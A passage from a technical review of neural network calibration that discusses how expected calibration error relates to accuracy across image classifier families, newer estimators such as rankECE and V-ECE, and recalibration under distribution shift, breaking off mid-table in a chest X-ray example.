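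When networks are overconfident, higher accuracy lowers ECE if confidence stays the same. This can't explain why the 110-layer ResNet of 2017 had more than three times LeNet's ECE, because the ResNet was more accurate. It could explain part of what Hekler and colleagues found in 2025, because their recent networks were underconfident, and higher accuracy then raises ECE. If a training recipe holds confidence down while other improvements raise accuracy, ECE grows even though the network's confidence hasn't changed.

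### Comparing models at the same accuracy

Yang and colleagues also checked how much this matters in practice. Using five sets of questions and three ways of getting a model's confidence, they compared small language models with large ones from the same family, and models reasoning at length before answering with the same models reasoning less or not at all. The larger one model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ordinary ECE tended to be relative to the other's, with a correlation of −0.67 between the two gaps.

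They then repeated the comparisons in three ways that control for accuracy:

- **Same outcomes.** They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This typically left about 78% of the questions.
- **Same mix of outcomes.** They kept every question but reweighted the more accurate model's answers. To compare a 90% model with a 70% one, each right answer would count 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 times and each wrong answer 0.3/0.1 = 3 times, which brings the weighted accuracy down to 70%.
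- **Same answers.** They had both models judge the same pool of candidate answers, including each other's.

The adjustment often reversed the rankings, in up to 53% of the comparisons by size and up to 65% of those by reasoning, depending on the setting. All three methods agreed with the ordinary ranking in only 28% of 120 comparisons by ECE. Most of the reversals remained when the researchers resampled the questions, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Reversals were much rarer when the two models differed by less than ten points in accuracy.

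That last result matters for image classifiers because the ConvNeXt and ViT that Hekler and colleagues compared differ by only 4.4 points. The reversal rates may not carry over to image classifiers, because two of the three methods for getting a confidence are not much like reading a softmax output. One asked the model for a number, and the other counted how often it repeated its answer.

### A confounder, or simply what calibration means

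Yang and colleagues call accuracy a confounder, meaning an outside factor that distorts a comparison. That makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a network estimates its own reliability. A network that gives every image a confidence of 0.95 makes no such estimate, but its ECE falls if its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. A developer would be wrong to credit that fall to a new way of training confidence.

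The opposite answer is that calibration *is* agreement between confidence and accuracy, and developers can improve the agreement by changing either. A physician who reads a confidence of 0.95 is badly misled if the network is right 70% of the time, but only slightly misled if it is right 90% of the time. It makes no difference to the physician or the patients whether developers narrow the gap by lowering the confidence or raising the accuracy.

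The matched comparisons also have a serious flaw as measures of calibration, since they can make a perfectly calibrated classifier look badly overconfident just because it is more accurate. Suppose one classifier is right 90% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.90, while another is right 70% of the time and always gives 0.70. Both are perfectly calibrated. If we reweight the first classifier's answers to 70% accuracy, its confidence is still 0.90, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.20, while the second's stays at 0. Keeping only the cases that both models got right or both got wrong can cause the same problem, because it selects cases by their outcome, and confidence is meant to be the probability of being right before the outcome is known.

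Yang and colleagues state that the reweighting assumes confidence on right answers, and confidence on wrong ones, each stay comparable when accuracy shifts. A classifier that stayed calibrated would usually violate this assumption, because its confidence would have to fall along with its accuracy. They present the matched comparisons as a supplement to the ordinary scores, which the comparisons don't seem able to replace.

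The second answer is better for deciding whether improving accuracy improves calibration by itself. If overconfident networks become better calibrated just by being right more often, that is one way it does. But this benefit ends once accuracy matches confidence, and further gains in accuracy then make ECE worse unless confidence also rises. Temperature scaling also provides most of the same benefit immediately, without any gain in accuracy.

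Temperature scaling may also offer a fairer way to control for accuracy. It usually brings a network's mean confidence close to its accuracy, leaving little of the gap $q-a$. The remaining ECE then comes mostly from confidence that is too high at some levels and too low at others. Minderer and colleagues compared networks after temperature scaling for a similar reason. Unlike the matched comparisons, temperature scaling does not change a perfectly calibrated classifier.

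### Reporting a second score

Whatever the merits of ECE, it shouldn't stand alone next to accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge applied several standard corrections to their vision transformer, along with the trick of giving every image the same confidence:

| Correction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.2273 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.2195 |
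| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 4.53% | 0.2413 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 5.06% | 0.2717 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.14% | 0.18% | 0.2751 |

Isotonic regression fits a correction that can take any shape as long as it never decreases. All four corrections greatly improve ECE, but only temperature scaling improves the Brier score.

Changes in training can have the same problem. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2021), in *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement*, trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with and without label smoothing. Smoothing cut ECE from 19.1% to 5.8% and slightly improved accuracy, but the network became worse at giving its right labels higher confidence than its wrong ones. Mixup had a similar effect. On CIFAR-10, smoothing worsened both ECE and the separation of right from wrong labels. Singh and colleagues suspect that these methods lower confidence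 on all images, which corrects average confidence but makes reliable and unreliable labels harder to tell apart.

Chidambaram and Ge recommend choosing a proper score first and then reporting it with its own calibration term. With the Brier score, researchers would report the score and the squared calibration error, and readers could subtract the error from the score to get the refinement term. They also designed a version of the reliability diagram that shows both. They point out that many influential papers, including those of Guo and colleagues, Minderer and colleagues, and Thulasidasan and colleagues, report or focus on just accuracy and ECE, but they don't dispute those papers' findings.

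This advice works best for changes to a single network, where a worse Brier score shows that a correction lowered ECE by discarding information. It is less useful for comparing different networks, because the Brier score still varies with accuracy and its calibration term still has to be estimated.

### Estimators without bins

Two methods from 2026 try to improve that estimate. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose rankECE, which needs no choice of bins. It sorts the predictions by confidence, takes the residual $A - C$ of each one, and multiplies neighbouring residuals together:

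$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(A_i-C_i)(A_{i+1}-C_{i+1})$$

Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.9 to images that it labels correctly 80% of the time. The residual is 0.1 for a right label and −0.9 for a wrong one, so the average is −0.1. The squared residuals average 0.17, nearly all of it due to chance. But whether one image is labelled correctly is independent of whether its neighbour is, so the product of their residuals averages $(-0.1)^2 = 0.01$, which is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. If the classifier were perfectly calibrated, these products would average zero.

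The method therefore has no noise floor. Chatterjee and Barber proved that its expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and that with at least four predictions this expected value is zero only for a perfectly calibrated classifier. The method also largely avoids cancellation within wide bins, since it compares only neighbours. It can still miss miscalibration that changes direction rapidly as confidence changes. Chatterjee and Barber cite a proof that every estimator, however much data it has, is far off for some classifiers unless we assume something about how the miscalibration varies. In simulations and on four models that judge whether product reviews are positive, rankECE was generally closer than binned estimates to the true error, or to the best available estimate of it.

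Removing the bias still leaves random error. For a perfectly calibrated classifier tested on 40,000 images, with confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, one of their theorems implies a standard error of about 0.0009. A network that is two percentage points off at every confidence level has a squared calibration error of only 0.0004, so rankECE couldn't reliably distinguish it from a perfectly calibrated one. The standard error is smaller for networks that give most images a confidence near 1, but many of the disputed differences on ImageNet are about two points.

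V-ECE, the method of Berta and colleagues, starts from an idea that Błasiok and colleagues had used in theory: a classifier is miscalibrated to the extent that someone could improve its predictions by correcting its confidence. The method goes as follows:

1. Divide the test images into five parts.
2. Fit a flexible correction on four of them, starting from temperature scaling and adding small decision trees.
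3. Apply the correction to the fifth part and record how much it reduces the loss.
4. Repeat for each part and average the results.

With the Brier score as the loss, this estimates the squared calibration error. To estimate ordinary ECE, the researchers use a special loss that depends only on the direction of the correction. In the example above, a correction that lowers the confidence of 0.9 scores $C - A$ on each image. That is −0.1 for the 80% of labels that are right and 0.9 for the 20% that are wrong, which averages 0.1, the gap between confidence and accuracy. A correction in the wrong direction would average −0.1. If the classifier were perfectly calibrated, either direction would average zero.

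Binned ECE uses the same images to fit its correction and to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance gaps inflate it. V-ECE measures how much a correction improves the predictions on images not used to fit it. A poor correction improves them less than the best one would, so on average V-ECE cannot exceed the true calibration error.

Berta and colleagues tested this on classifiers of tabular data, using artificial outcomes so that they knew the true calibration error. For ordinary ECE with two labels, most estimators that reuse their test data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. The V-ECE estimate was typically 84% of the true error. With more than two labels, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five methods they compared.

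The results were less clear-cut for top-label calibration, the case that matters most here. It is a two-outcome problem, and for ordinary ECE with two outcomes, V-ECE was not significantly more accurate than 15 bins of equal size. Estimators that reuse their test data were also better at ranking models by calibration error, even though their values were usually too high. A study of whether accuracy and calibration are correlated depends on that ranking, so it wouldn't necessarily benefit from switching to V-ECE.

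The link between accuracy and ECE is a property of the exact ECE, not of its estimate, so neither method weakens it. But V-ECE can also estimate the overconfident and underconfident parts of the calibration error separately. Researchers could use this to check whether a steady shift from overconfidence to underconfidence explains a correlation as low as 15.2%.

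## Whether the answer depends on which networks are compared

The correlation between accuracy and calibration depends on which networks are compared, so even a perfect estimate of calibration error would not settle the dispute. Guo and colleagues compared a handful of designs, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 networks, and nearly half of the networks that Ren and colleagues list are ConvNeXts. None of these sets is a random sample of the classifiers people use.

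### How a correlation can change sign

Take a positive correlation to mean that the more accurate networks are better calibrated. Here are three imaginary families, each with a small, a medium and a large network:

| Family | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 70%, 72%, 74% | 6.0%, 7.0%, 8.0% |
| Middle | 76%, 78%, 80% | 3.5%, 4.5%, 5.5% |
| Newest | 82%, 84%, 86% | 1.0%, 2.0%, 3.0% |

Within each family, more accurate networks are always worse calibrated, so the rank correlation between accuracy and calibration is −1. Across all nine networks it is +0.8, because each new family starts out better calibrated than the last. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Which correlation is relevant depends on the developer's decision, since enlarging a network worsens calibration but switching to a newer family improves it.

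Families can also have opposite trends that cancel out. Suppose one family's ECE rises from 2% to 4% to 6% as its accuracy goes from 76% to 78% to 80%. Another's falls from 7% to 5% to 3% as its accuracy goes from 77% to 79% to 81%. Since lower ECE means better calibration, the correlation between accuracy and calibration is −1 in the first family and +1 in the second, but −0.09 across all six networks. If a researcher left out the first and last networks of the first family, the correlation would be +0.8.

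### Opposite trends in 523 classifiers

Something like the second example happens with real networks. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured 523 trained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. Across all of them, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was nearly zero, and so was the correlation between size and ECE. Within families the picture was very different:

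| Family | Networks | Correlation of accuracy with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.29 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.22 |
| ViT | 31 | −0.17 |
| XCiT | 28 | 0.89 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.09 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.78 |
| RegNetY | 12 | −0.98 |
| DLA | 10 | −0.90 |
| BiT | 8 | −0.81 |

DLA, a convolutional design, gets worse calibrated as its networks become larger and more accurate, while XCiT, a transformer variant, gets better calibrated. Of the 43 families, 22 have a positive correlation, 20 a negative one, and one a correlation of zero. If we knew only that a developer had moved to a more accurate network in the same family, our prediction of whether ECE rose or fell would be little better than chance.

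Galil and colleagues write that each family tends to have a strong correlation in one direction or the other, but this is true mainly of the small families. Nineteen families have a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction, and XCiT is the only one with more than 12 networks. Some of these values may be due to luck. Four networks in random order would give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve, and three families with perfect correlations have only four networks. Luck is a poor explanation for DLA and XCiT, however, because the Fisher transformation gives them rough 95% intervals of −0.98 to −0.62 and 0.77 to 0.95, which don't overlap. The largest families may have weaker correlations partly because they mix several training recipes.

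Galil and colleagues agree fairly well with Minderer and colleagues about the families both studied. In Minderer and colleagues' 2021 study, larger BiTs and ViTs were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images, and ResNeXts trained on hashtags were the exception. Galil and colleagues found correlations between size and calibration of −0.85 for BiT, −0.67 for ViT and 0.80 for weakly supervised ResNeXts, though there were only four of these ResNeXts. So studies can agree on the trends within families and still reach different overall conclusions, because they include different families and different numbers of networks from each.

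### The same design with different training

Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that another network, the teacher, gives to each image. In the table, the correlation for XCiT is 0.89 without distillation and 0.09 with it. The full list includes three other designs both with and without distillation, and the correlation is lower with distillation for all three. For PiT, another transformer, it falls from 1.00 to −1.00, but each of these three comparisons includes only four distilled networks, so the size of the change means little. Still, the XCiT result makes it doubtful that the trend within a family is a fixed property of the design.

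Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that had the same design and training except for one change. Distillation improved ECE more than adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), pre-training on a larger dataset, or learning partly from unlabelled or loosely labelled images. It seemed to help even when the teacher was much worse calibrated. Removing parts of a network without distillation didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come from making the student smaller.

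They do not establish why distillation works. One possible reason is that the teacher's probabilities are soft targets, which discourage extreme confidence much as label smoothing does. Unlike the targets in label smoothing, the teacher's can be softer for an ambiguous photograph than for a clear one.

The results for ViTs are similarly puzzling. Galil and colleagues compared seven training recipes for ViTs. Three produced ViTs that outperformed every other design in the collection, both in ECE and in giving right labels higher confidence than wrong ones. The other four recipes, applied to the same basic design, did not. The researchers set aside pre-training, the choice of optimizer, and advanced ways of altering the training images as explanations. That left the batch size, the number of images a network processes between updates to its weights. The successful recipes used 4,096 and the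 others at most 2,048, which may be too small a difference to explain the gap in performance.

CutMix may also explain the gap, since all four of the weaker recipes used it at a strength of 1.0 and none of the three better ones used it. Two of the best recipes did without advanced image alterations, so Galil and colleagues doubt that such alterations explain the gap. But we would expect the same pattern if CutMix harmed calibration, and mixing labels, as CutMix does, can make networks underconfident. With only seven recipes, the match could easily be a coincidence. Training the same ViT with and without CutMix would be a much better test.

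### Thousands of small networks with one recipe

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) mostly avoided the problem of differing training recipes by using NATS-Bench, a collection of small convolutional networks built for research on automatic network design. One part of the collection has 6,466 networks that differ in how their layers connect, and the other has 32,768 that differ in the number of filters per layer. Networks in the same part share a basic skeleton and a training procedure. Each was trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet with very small images, which makes 117,702 trained networks in all.

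The result on accuracy comes from a much smaller group, the 6,466 networks from the first part that were trained on CIFAR-10. Among those with accuracy above 90%, higher accuracy went with lower ECE. The pattern disappeared when Tao and colleagues included all the networks, some of which were right on only about 40% of the images. Similarly, when they ranked the networks by accuracy, accuracy and ECE were strongly related among the top 1,000 but not among the top 4,000.

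This is surprising, because narrowing a sample to more similar networks usually weakens a correlation by making chance differences matter more. A correlation that appears only among the most accurate networks suggests that ECE first rises and later falls as accuracy improves.

The rule proposed by Carrell and colleagues, that ECE is at most roughly the difference between test error and training error, would predict such a bend. A very weak network does badly on both training and test images, so the difference is small and its ECE must be low. A stronger network does better on its training images than on new ones, so the difference is larger and its ECE can be higher. Once networks fit their training images almost perfectly, the difference is roughly the test error, which falls as accuracy improves.

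Tao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results on network size fit it. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose over the first few size groups and then fell. On the small-image ImageNet, where networks of increasing width never got much above 45% accuracy, ECE kept rising, from 3% to 8% as the number of filters per layer went from 8 to 64. A researcher would have concluded that more accurate networks are better calibrated if they had tested only strong CIFAR-10 networks, and worse calibrated if they had tested only the small-image ImageNet.

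Tao and colleagues suggest that survivorship bias may explain the older finding that larger networks are worse calibrated. Researchers rarely publish results for weak architectures, so small networks that are also badly calibrated are missing from the literature.

Their study also suggests that results from one dataset may not hold on another. The ranking of architectures by ECE on CIFAR-10 was only weakly correlated with the ranking on CIFAR-100. It was uncorrelated with the ranking on the small-image ImageNet, and among the 1,000 most accurate networks the correlation between those two rankings was negative. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and the small-image ImageNet agreed somewhat better. Guo and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-100, whereas the later studies used full-size ImageNet, so some of the conflict between their results may come from the data rather than the networks.

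Temperature scaling also changed the rankings. For CIFAR-10 networks, the rankings by ECE before and after scaling were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 by Kendall's measure, which counts how often two rankings put a pair of networks in the same order. Part of this is probably noise, since rankings by ECE with 15 bins and with 100 bins had a correlation of only 0.45 after scaling.

Galil and colleagues, by contrast, found that the ranking of families stayed similar after temperature scaling, although the gap between the worst families and the middling ones nearly closed. The two findings are compatible. Differences between families that vary in both design and training are probably large enough to persist after scaling, while differences between small networks that share a skeleton and a training recipe may not be.

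The weakness of this evidence is that the networks are so alike. They are all small convolutional networks, and a bend found among them on CIFAR-10 may not exist among large ImageNet networks. (Tao and colleagues also tested 11 vision transformers and drew similar conclusions about datasets and temperature scaling, but 11 is too few to trace a curve.)

### A weak correlation in 326 classifiers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet classifiers, including accuracy, calibration, size and several kinds of robustness. Its calibration error is the geometric mean of ECE and a second measure, ACE, which treats each label separately and adapts its bins to the predictions. On any image, nearly all of the thousand labels get a probability close to zero, so ACE is tiny. An ECE of 4% and an ACE of 0.05% would give a combined error of 0.0045, which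 is about the average in the study. The combined errors therefore can't be compared with ordinary ECEs, and they depend partly on the probabilities of labels the classifier didn't choose.

The paper is inconsistent about the main result. In one passage, accuracy has a significant negative correlation with calibration error. In another, calibration error correlates significantly with only three properties: accuracy on images in unfamiliar styles, even performance across labels, and reliance on shapes rather than textures. The full table of correlations in the appendix supports the first passage, with a correlation of −0.12 for accuracy and a p-value of 0.03, so accuracy should have been a fourth property on the list.

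The rank correlation between accuracy and calibration is 0.12, where a positive value means that more accurate networks are better calibrated. More accurate networks were therefore slightly better calibrated, but the relationship is very weak. Accuracy ranks account for only about 1.4% (the square of 0.12) of the variation in calibration ranks. The nine properties form 36 pairs, and if all 36 were unrelated, about one would have a p-value of 0.03 or less by chance. Ren and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.152, which they write as 15.2%, with far fewer networks.

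Hesse and colleagues then examined convolutional networks and transformers separately. Higher accuracy went with higher calibration error among the convolutional networks and with lower calibration error among the transformers, but neither correlation was significant.

A correlation as weak as 0.12 can come from a handful of unusual networks. Suppose that accuracy and calibration were unrelated in most of the collection, but that 14 of the 326 networks were both the least accurate and the worst calibrated. Those 14 alone would produce a correlation of about 0.12. If a fraction *f* of the networks is in last place on both counts and the rest show no relationship, the expected correlation is

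$$\rho \approx 3f(1-f)$$

and 14 out of 326 makes *f* about 0.043.

Vision-language models may be such a group. They learn from images paired with text, and can classify an image by choosing the label whose text fits it best, without training on ImageNet's labels. Hesse and colleagues compared 24 of them with ordinary classifiers of the same underlying design. The vision-language models were less accurate (74% against 81%) and had a higher calibration error (0.0337 against 0.0044). Including more or fewer of them could easily change the overall correlation. They also scored much higher on the three properties in the paper's list, which could explain why all three seem to be correlated with poor calibration.

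### Four combinations of gains and losses

Hesse and colleagues made several other comparisons between matched groups of networks:

| Change | Networks per group | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training set, convolutional networks | 14 | 82% → 84% | 0.0048 → 0.0026 |
| Larger training set, transformers | 16 | 81% → 84% | 0.0046 → 0.0027 |
| Self-supervised pre-training, then training the whole network | 25 | 81% → 84% | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
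| Self-supervised pre-training, then training only the last layer | 13 | 81% → 75% | 0.0047 → 0.0029 |
| Adversarial training | 11 | 82% → 74% | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |

All four combinations of better or worse accuracy and calibration occur. A larger training set improved both, and adversarial training worsened both. Of the two kinds of self-supervised network, which are pre-trained on images without labels, one had better accuracy but worse calibration, and the other had the reverse. Only the effect of the larger training set on calibration error was significant at the usual 5% level, so the other comparisons are weaker evidence. But they show how accuracy and calibration could be positively correlated in a collection with many networks of one kind and negatively correlated in a collection with many of another.

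Hesse and colleagues' finding that larger training sets improve calibration is harder to reconcile with other studies. Galil and colleagues found that pre-training on the larger ImageNet collection improved ECE only slightly, and Minderer and colleagues found no consistent effect of extra images after temperature scaling. The difference may be partly because Hesse and colleagues matched their networks less strictly. For example, they paired an ordinary ResNet-50 with the BiT version, which has its own training recipe. They also measured the networks as published, without temperature scaling, so the extra data may have corrected the overall level of confidence, which scaling would also have corrected.

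The effects of size and pre-training are also easy to confuse, because the largest networks often have the most pre-training. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that calibration tended to get worse with size. It also compared two ViTs of the same size, one trained from scratch and one with self-supervised pre-training, and attributed the second one's better calibration to its pre-training.

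### Repeating older studies with similar networks

When their results conflicted with earlier work, Hesse and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks like those in the original study, which is a good way to test whether the choice of networks explains the conflict. It worked well for an earlier paper's finding that adversarial training improves calibration. With three ResNet designs like those in that paper, Hesse and colleagues found the same, with an average ECE of 0.09 with adversarial training and 0.27 without. Across their wider set of 11 pairs, calibration was worse with adversarial training, but not significantly.

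Hesse and colleagues also tried to repeat two other findings about calibration, with less convincing results. Minderer and colleagues had found that longer training slightly worsens the calibration of BiTs. Hesse and colleagues had no suitable BiTs, so they compared five ordinary ResNets with versions trained for longer under a newer recipe. ECE rose from 4.0% to 10.3% with 300 passes through the data but only to 8.5% with 600, so the longer of the two new training runs gave better calibration. They count this as a successful reproduction, but the new recipe also changed the training loss, the optimizer and the alterations to the images.

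In Hesse and colleagues' wider set of 19 networks, the same recipe lowered calibration error. They attribute the reversal to the choice of networks, but the change of measure could also explain it, because the first comparison used ECE alone and the second used the combined measure.

Hesse and colleagues also report that they could not reproduce Guo and colleagues' finding that more accurate networks are worse calibrated. They tested the two ImageNet designs from 2017, and the ResNet was both more accurate than the DenseNet (78.3% against 77.1%) and better calibrated (an ECE of about 5% against 6%). But Guo and colleagues had reported almost the same results for those two networks. They based their finding on CIFAR-100, the comparison with LeNet, and the experiments with depth and width, none of which Hesse and colleagues repeated.

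### Vision-language models disagree too

Some vision-language models are well calibrated. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Galil and colleagues found it to be among the better calibrated networks in their collection. Its best version, with an extra layer trained on ImageNet, had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than that of 96% of the other networks. Hesse and colleagues cite research showing that the original CLIP is fairly well calibrated but that versions trained on other collections of images and text can be worse. Their own group of models included many such versions and successors to CLIP. A study's findings about vision-language models could therefore depend on which ones it included.

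*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared CLIP models with supervised ones on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. The CLIP models were more accurate there but had higher expected calibration error. The paper concludes that training data and objectives may matter more than architecture, whereas Minderer and colleagues emphasized architecture.

The same paper found that an ordinary ConvNeXt was better calibrated than an ordinary ViT on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues found the reverse, with the ViT's ECE more than five percentage points lower. Networks that share the name "ViT" or "ConvNeXt" are trained in very different ways, so both results can be right, but neither supports a general statement about the two designs.

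Medical versions show the same variety. *MVC-Bench* tested eight vision-language models on retinal photographs, tissue samples and chest X-rays, with several calibration methods. The correlation between accuracy and calibration depended on the model and the method, but these correlations compare datasets, not networks. A hospital therefore can't use them, or the trends that Minderer and colleagues found across damaged and undamaged images, to judge whether the more accurate of two models is also the better calibrated. *MVC-Bench* had only two chest X-ray datasets, and two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlations of exactly 1 and −1 for those images are uninformative.

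Its comparisons between models on the same images are more useful. MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP were both trained on medical images and text. On one set of chest X-rays, MedCLIP had an accuracy of 65.8% and an ECE of 24.0%, while BioMedCLIP had an accuracy of 73.6% and an ECE of 7.8%. The researchers suggest that BioMedCLIP benefited from much broader pre-training data.

In another test, they adapted one model to retinal photographs in six ways. One method reached about 72% accuracy with an ECE of about 11.5%, while three others had broadly similar accuracy and ECEs below 5%. When they trained each model three times from different random starting points, the standard deviation of its ECE ranged from 0.25 percentage points for the most stable model to 2.49 for the least stable. Many studies measure a single trained copy of each network, so some published differences of one or two points between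 networks may be due to chance.

Model size also did not reliably predict calibration in models that answer written questions about medical images, which are less like ordinary classifiers. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found that moving to a larger model in the same family improved calibration in 8 of 15 comparisons and worsened it in 7.

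### How much of the conflict the choice of networks explains

The choice of networks can explain the broad disagreement between published studies. The pessimistic 2017 result came from enlarging networks within one family and from comparing new designs with a much older one, on a small dataset that large networks could nearly memorize. The optimistic 2021 result came from comparing different families at a time when the newest ones were well calibrated. The pessimistic 2025 result came from six networks, several of them trained in ways that probably lower confidence. Studies that pool hundreds of networks mix these effects and find a correlation near zero.

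A pooled correlation near zero is therefore not good evidence that improving accuracy doesn't affect calibration. It gives every network in a public collection the same weight, regardless of how many people use it, and it can hide a strong effect within the family of networks a developer is working on. But it does show that accuracy is not, in general, a reliable way to choose a well-calibrated network from a mixed collection.

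The choice of networks cannot explain why the families differ. Nobody has shown why calibration worsens with size in DLA but improves in XCiT, or why distillation largely removes XCiT's trend. The gap between the good and bad ViT recipes and the effect of larger training sets are also unsettled. Comparing more published networks is unlikely to answer these questions, because design, data and training recipe usually change together. Researchers would have to train the same designs with several recipes and measure calibration before and after temperature scaling.

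## Whether calibration holds when the images change

Most of the calibration errors quoted so far come from test images that resemble the training images. After deployment, a classifier also receives images that differ from them, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, fog covers the road, or a satellite photographs a field through cloud. On such images, accuracy usually falls more than confidence does, so the classifier becomes more overconfident or less underconfident.

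### Why confidence falls too slowly

*Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives some typical figures. An ordinary network was right on 96.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images and had an ECE of 1.5%. On damaged versions of such images, its accuracy was 69.8% and its ECE 14.8%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell by about 13 points, from 97.7% to 84.6%, while its accuracy fell by 26. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.3% on undamaged images, but only to 10.7% on damaged ones.

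So confidence does fall on unfamiliar images, but not by enough. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), a network's predictions often move towards one fixed prediction as its inputs get further from the training data. This is roughly the best prediction possible without seeing the image. If all labels are equally common, it gives each of them the same probability. A network that made this prediction would be calibrated again, because its confidence and accuracy would both be at chance level. Networks are overconfident on images where their predictions have not yet moved that far, and some networks' predictions never do.

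*A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) offers a reason for the lag. Just before its last layer, a network has turned the image into a list of numbers, *h*. Apart from a constant, the logit for label *k* is

$$z_k = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert w_k \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

where $w_k$ is the list of weights for that label and $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two lists. The angle depends on how well the image matches the label. The length $\lVert h \rVert$ multiplies every logit at once, so it works like a temperature in reverse, and halving it has the same effect as a temperature of 2. If damaged images produced a shorter *h*, the network would in effect raise its own temperature for them.

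This mostly didn't happen in the ResNet that the researchers followed through training. Random noise in the images changed the angles more and more as training went on, but hardly changed the length. Across four networks and three kinds of noise, greater length went with higher ECE. This is only a correlation, but it fits with how these networks lose accuracy on noisy images without losing much confidence.

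### A temperature fitted on clean images

Temperature scaling fits a single number using labelled images, and developers usually have only clean labelled images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of whether this correction still works when the images change. They damaged images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, each at five strengths, producing 80 damaged test sets per collection. They also tested ensembles, averaging the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

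| ECE over the 80 damaged test sets | Ordinary ResNet | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |

The table shows that temperature scaling still helped on typical damaged images, although later papers often cite this paper for the finding that the method fails under shift. On ImageNet, however, it removed less than a third of the median calibration error, and ensembles did much better. The benefit of ensembles doesn't seem to come from their larger total size, since doubling the number of filters in a single CIFAR-10 network improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or heavy damage.

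The clean temperature helped here because it lowers the confidence of a network that is overconfident on clean images. Confidence should be even lower on the shifted images, so the correction is in the right direction but too small. If a network is underconfident on clean images, the fitted temperature raises its confidence, which is the wrong direction for the shifted images.

### Networks that start out underconfident

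In 2025, Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. They also tested their six networks on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Of these, 95 came from ImageNet-C (19 kinds of damage, four more than the standard set, at five severities each), and the other two were ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. As the damage got worse, ECE rose for the older networks, as expected, but fell along with accuracy for the recent ones.

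As with EfficientNet-NoisyStudent in the 2021 study, the shift cancels the initial error. Imagine an underconfident network that loses six points of confidence for every ten points of accuracy, and suppose for simplicity that recalibration on clean images adds nine points of confidence everywhere:

| Damage | Accuracy | Confidence | Error | Confidence after recalibration | Error after recalibration |
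|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 77% | 9 points under | 86% | 0 |
| Mild | 76% | 71% | 5 points under | 80% | 4 points over |
| Moderate | 66% | 65% | 1 point under | 74% | 8 points over |
| Severe | 56% | 59% | 3 points over | 68% | 12 points over |

This network's confidence responds to image damage just as badly as before, although without recalibration the network looks robust and is best calibrated when a third of its labels are wrong. It starts out underconfident by about the right amount to offset moderate damage, and heavier damage would make it overconfident like any other network. Recalibration removes the initial underconfidence, which clearly improves calibration on clean images but clearly worsens it on badly damaged ones.

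The real networks followed this pattern fairly closely. At the two highest severities of damage, recalibration on clean images raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points. It also raised EVA's ECE on ImageNetV2, whose photographs are quite close to the originals. Recalibration helped ConvNeXt on ImageNetV2, but on ImageNet-A it left ConvNeXt with a higher ECE than it had without it. The older ResNet and ViT improved on both datasets, though more on ImageNetV2. As on clean images, Swin's calibration hardly changed with any correction.

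After recalibration, the recent networks still had lower ECEs than the older ones, even under severe shift. Hekler and colleagues therefore recommend ConvNeXt, and suggest that under shift, choosing the right network may matter more than recalibrating it afterwards. Their evidence is limited to six networks and ordinary photographs.

### The same problem between two hospitals

A recent study of chest X-rays found that a calibration correction went in the wrong direction under a real, rather than simulated, change in the images. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, using a Stanford collection called CheXpert. They then fitted, on CheXpert images, a separate temperature for each network and condition. All four temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82, which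 means that the networks were underconfident on those images. They then applied the same temperatures to MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system.

| Network and condition | ECE on MIMIC-CXR | ECE with the CheXpert temperature | Confidence when wrong | The same with the CheXpert temperature |
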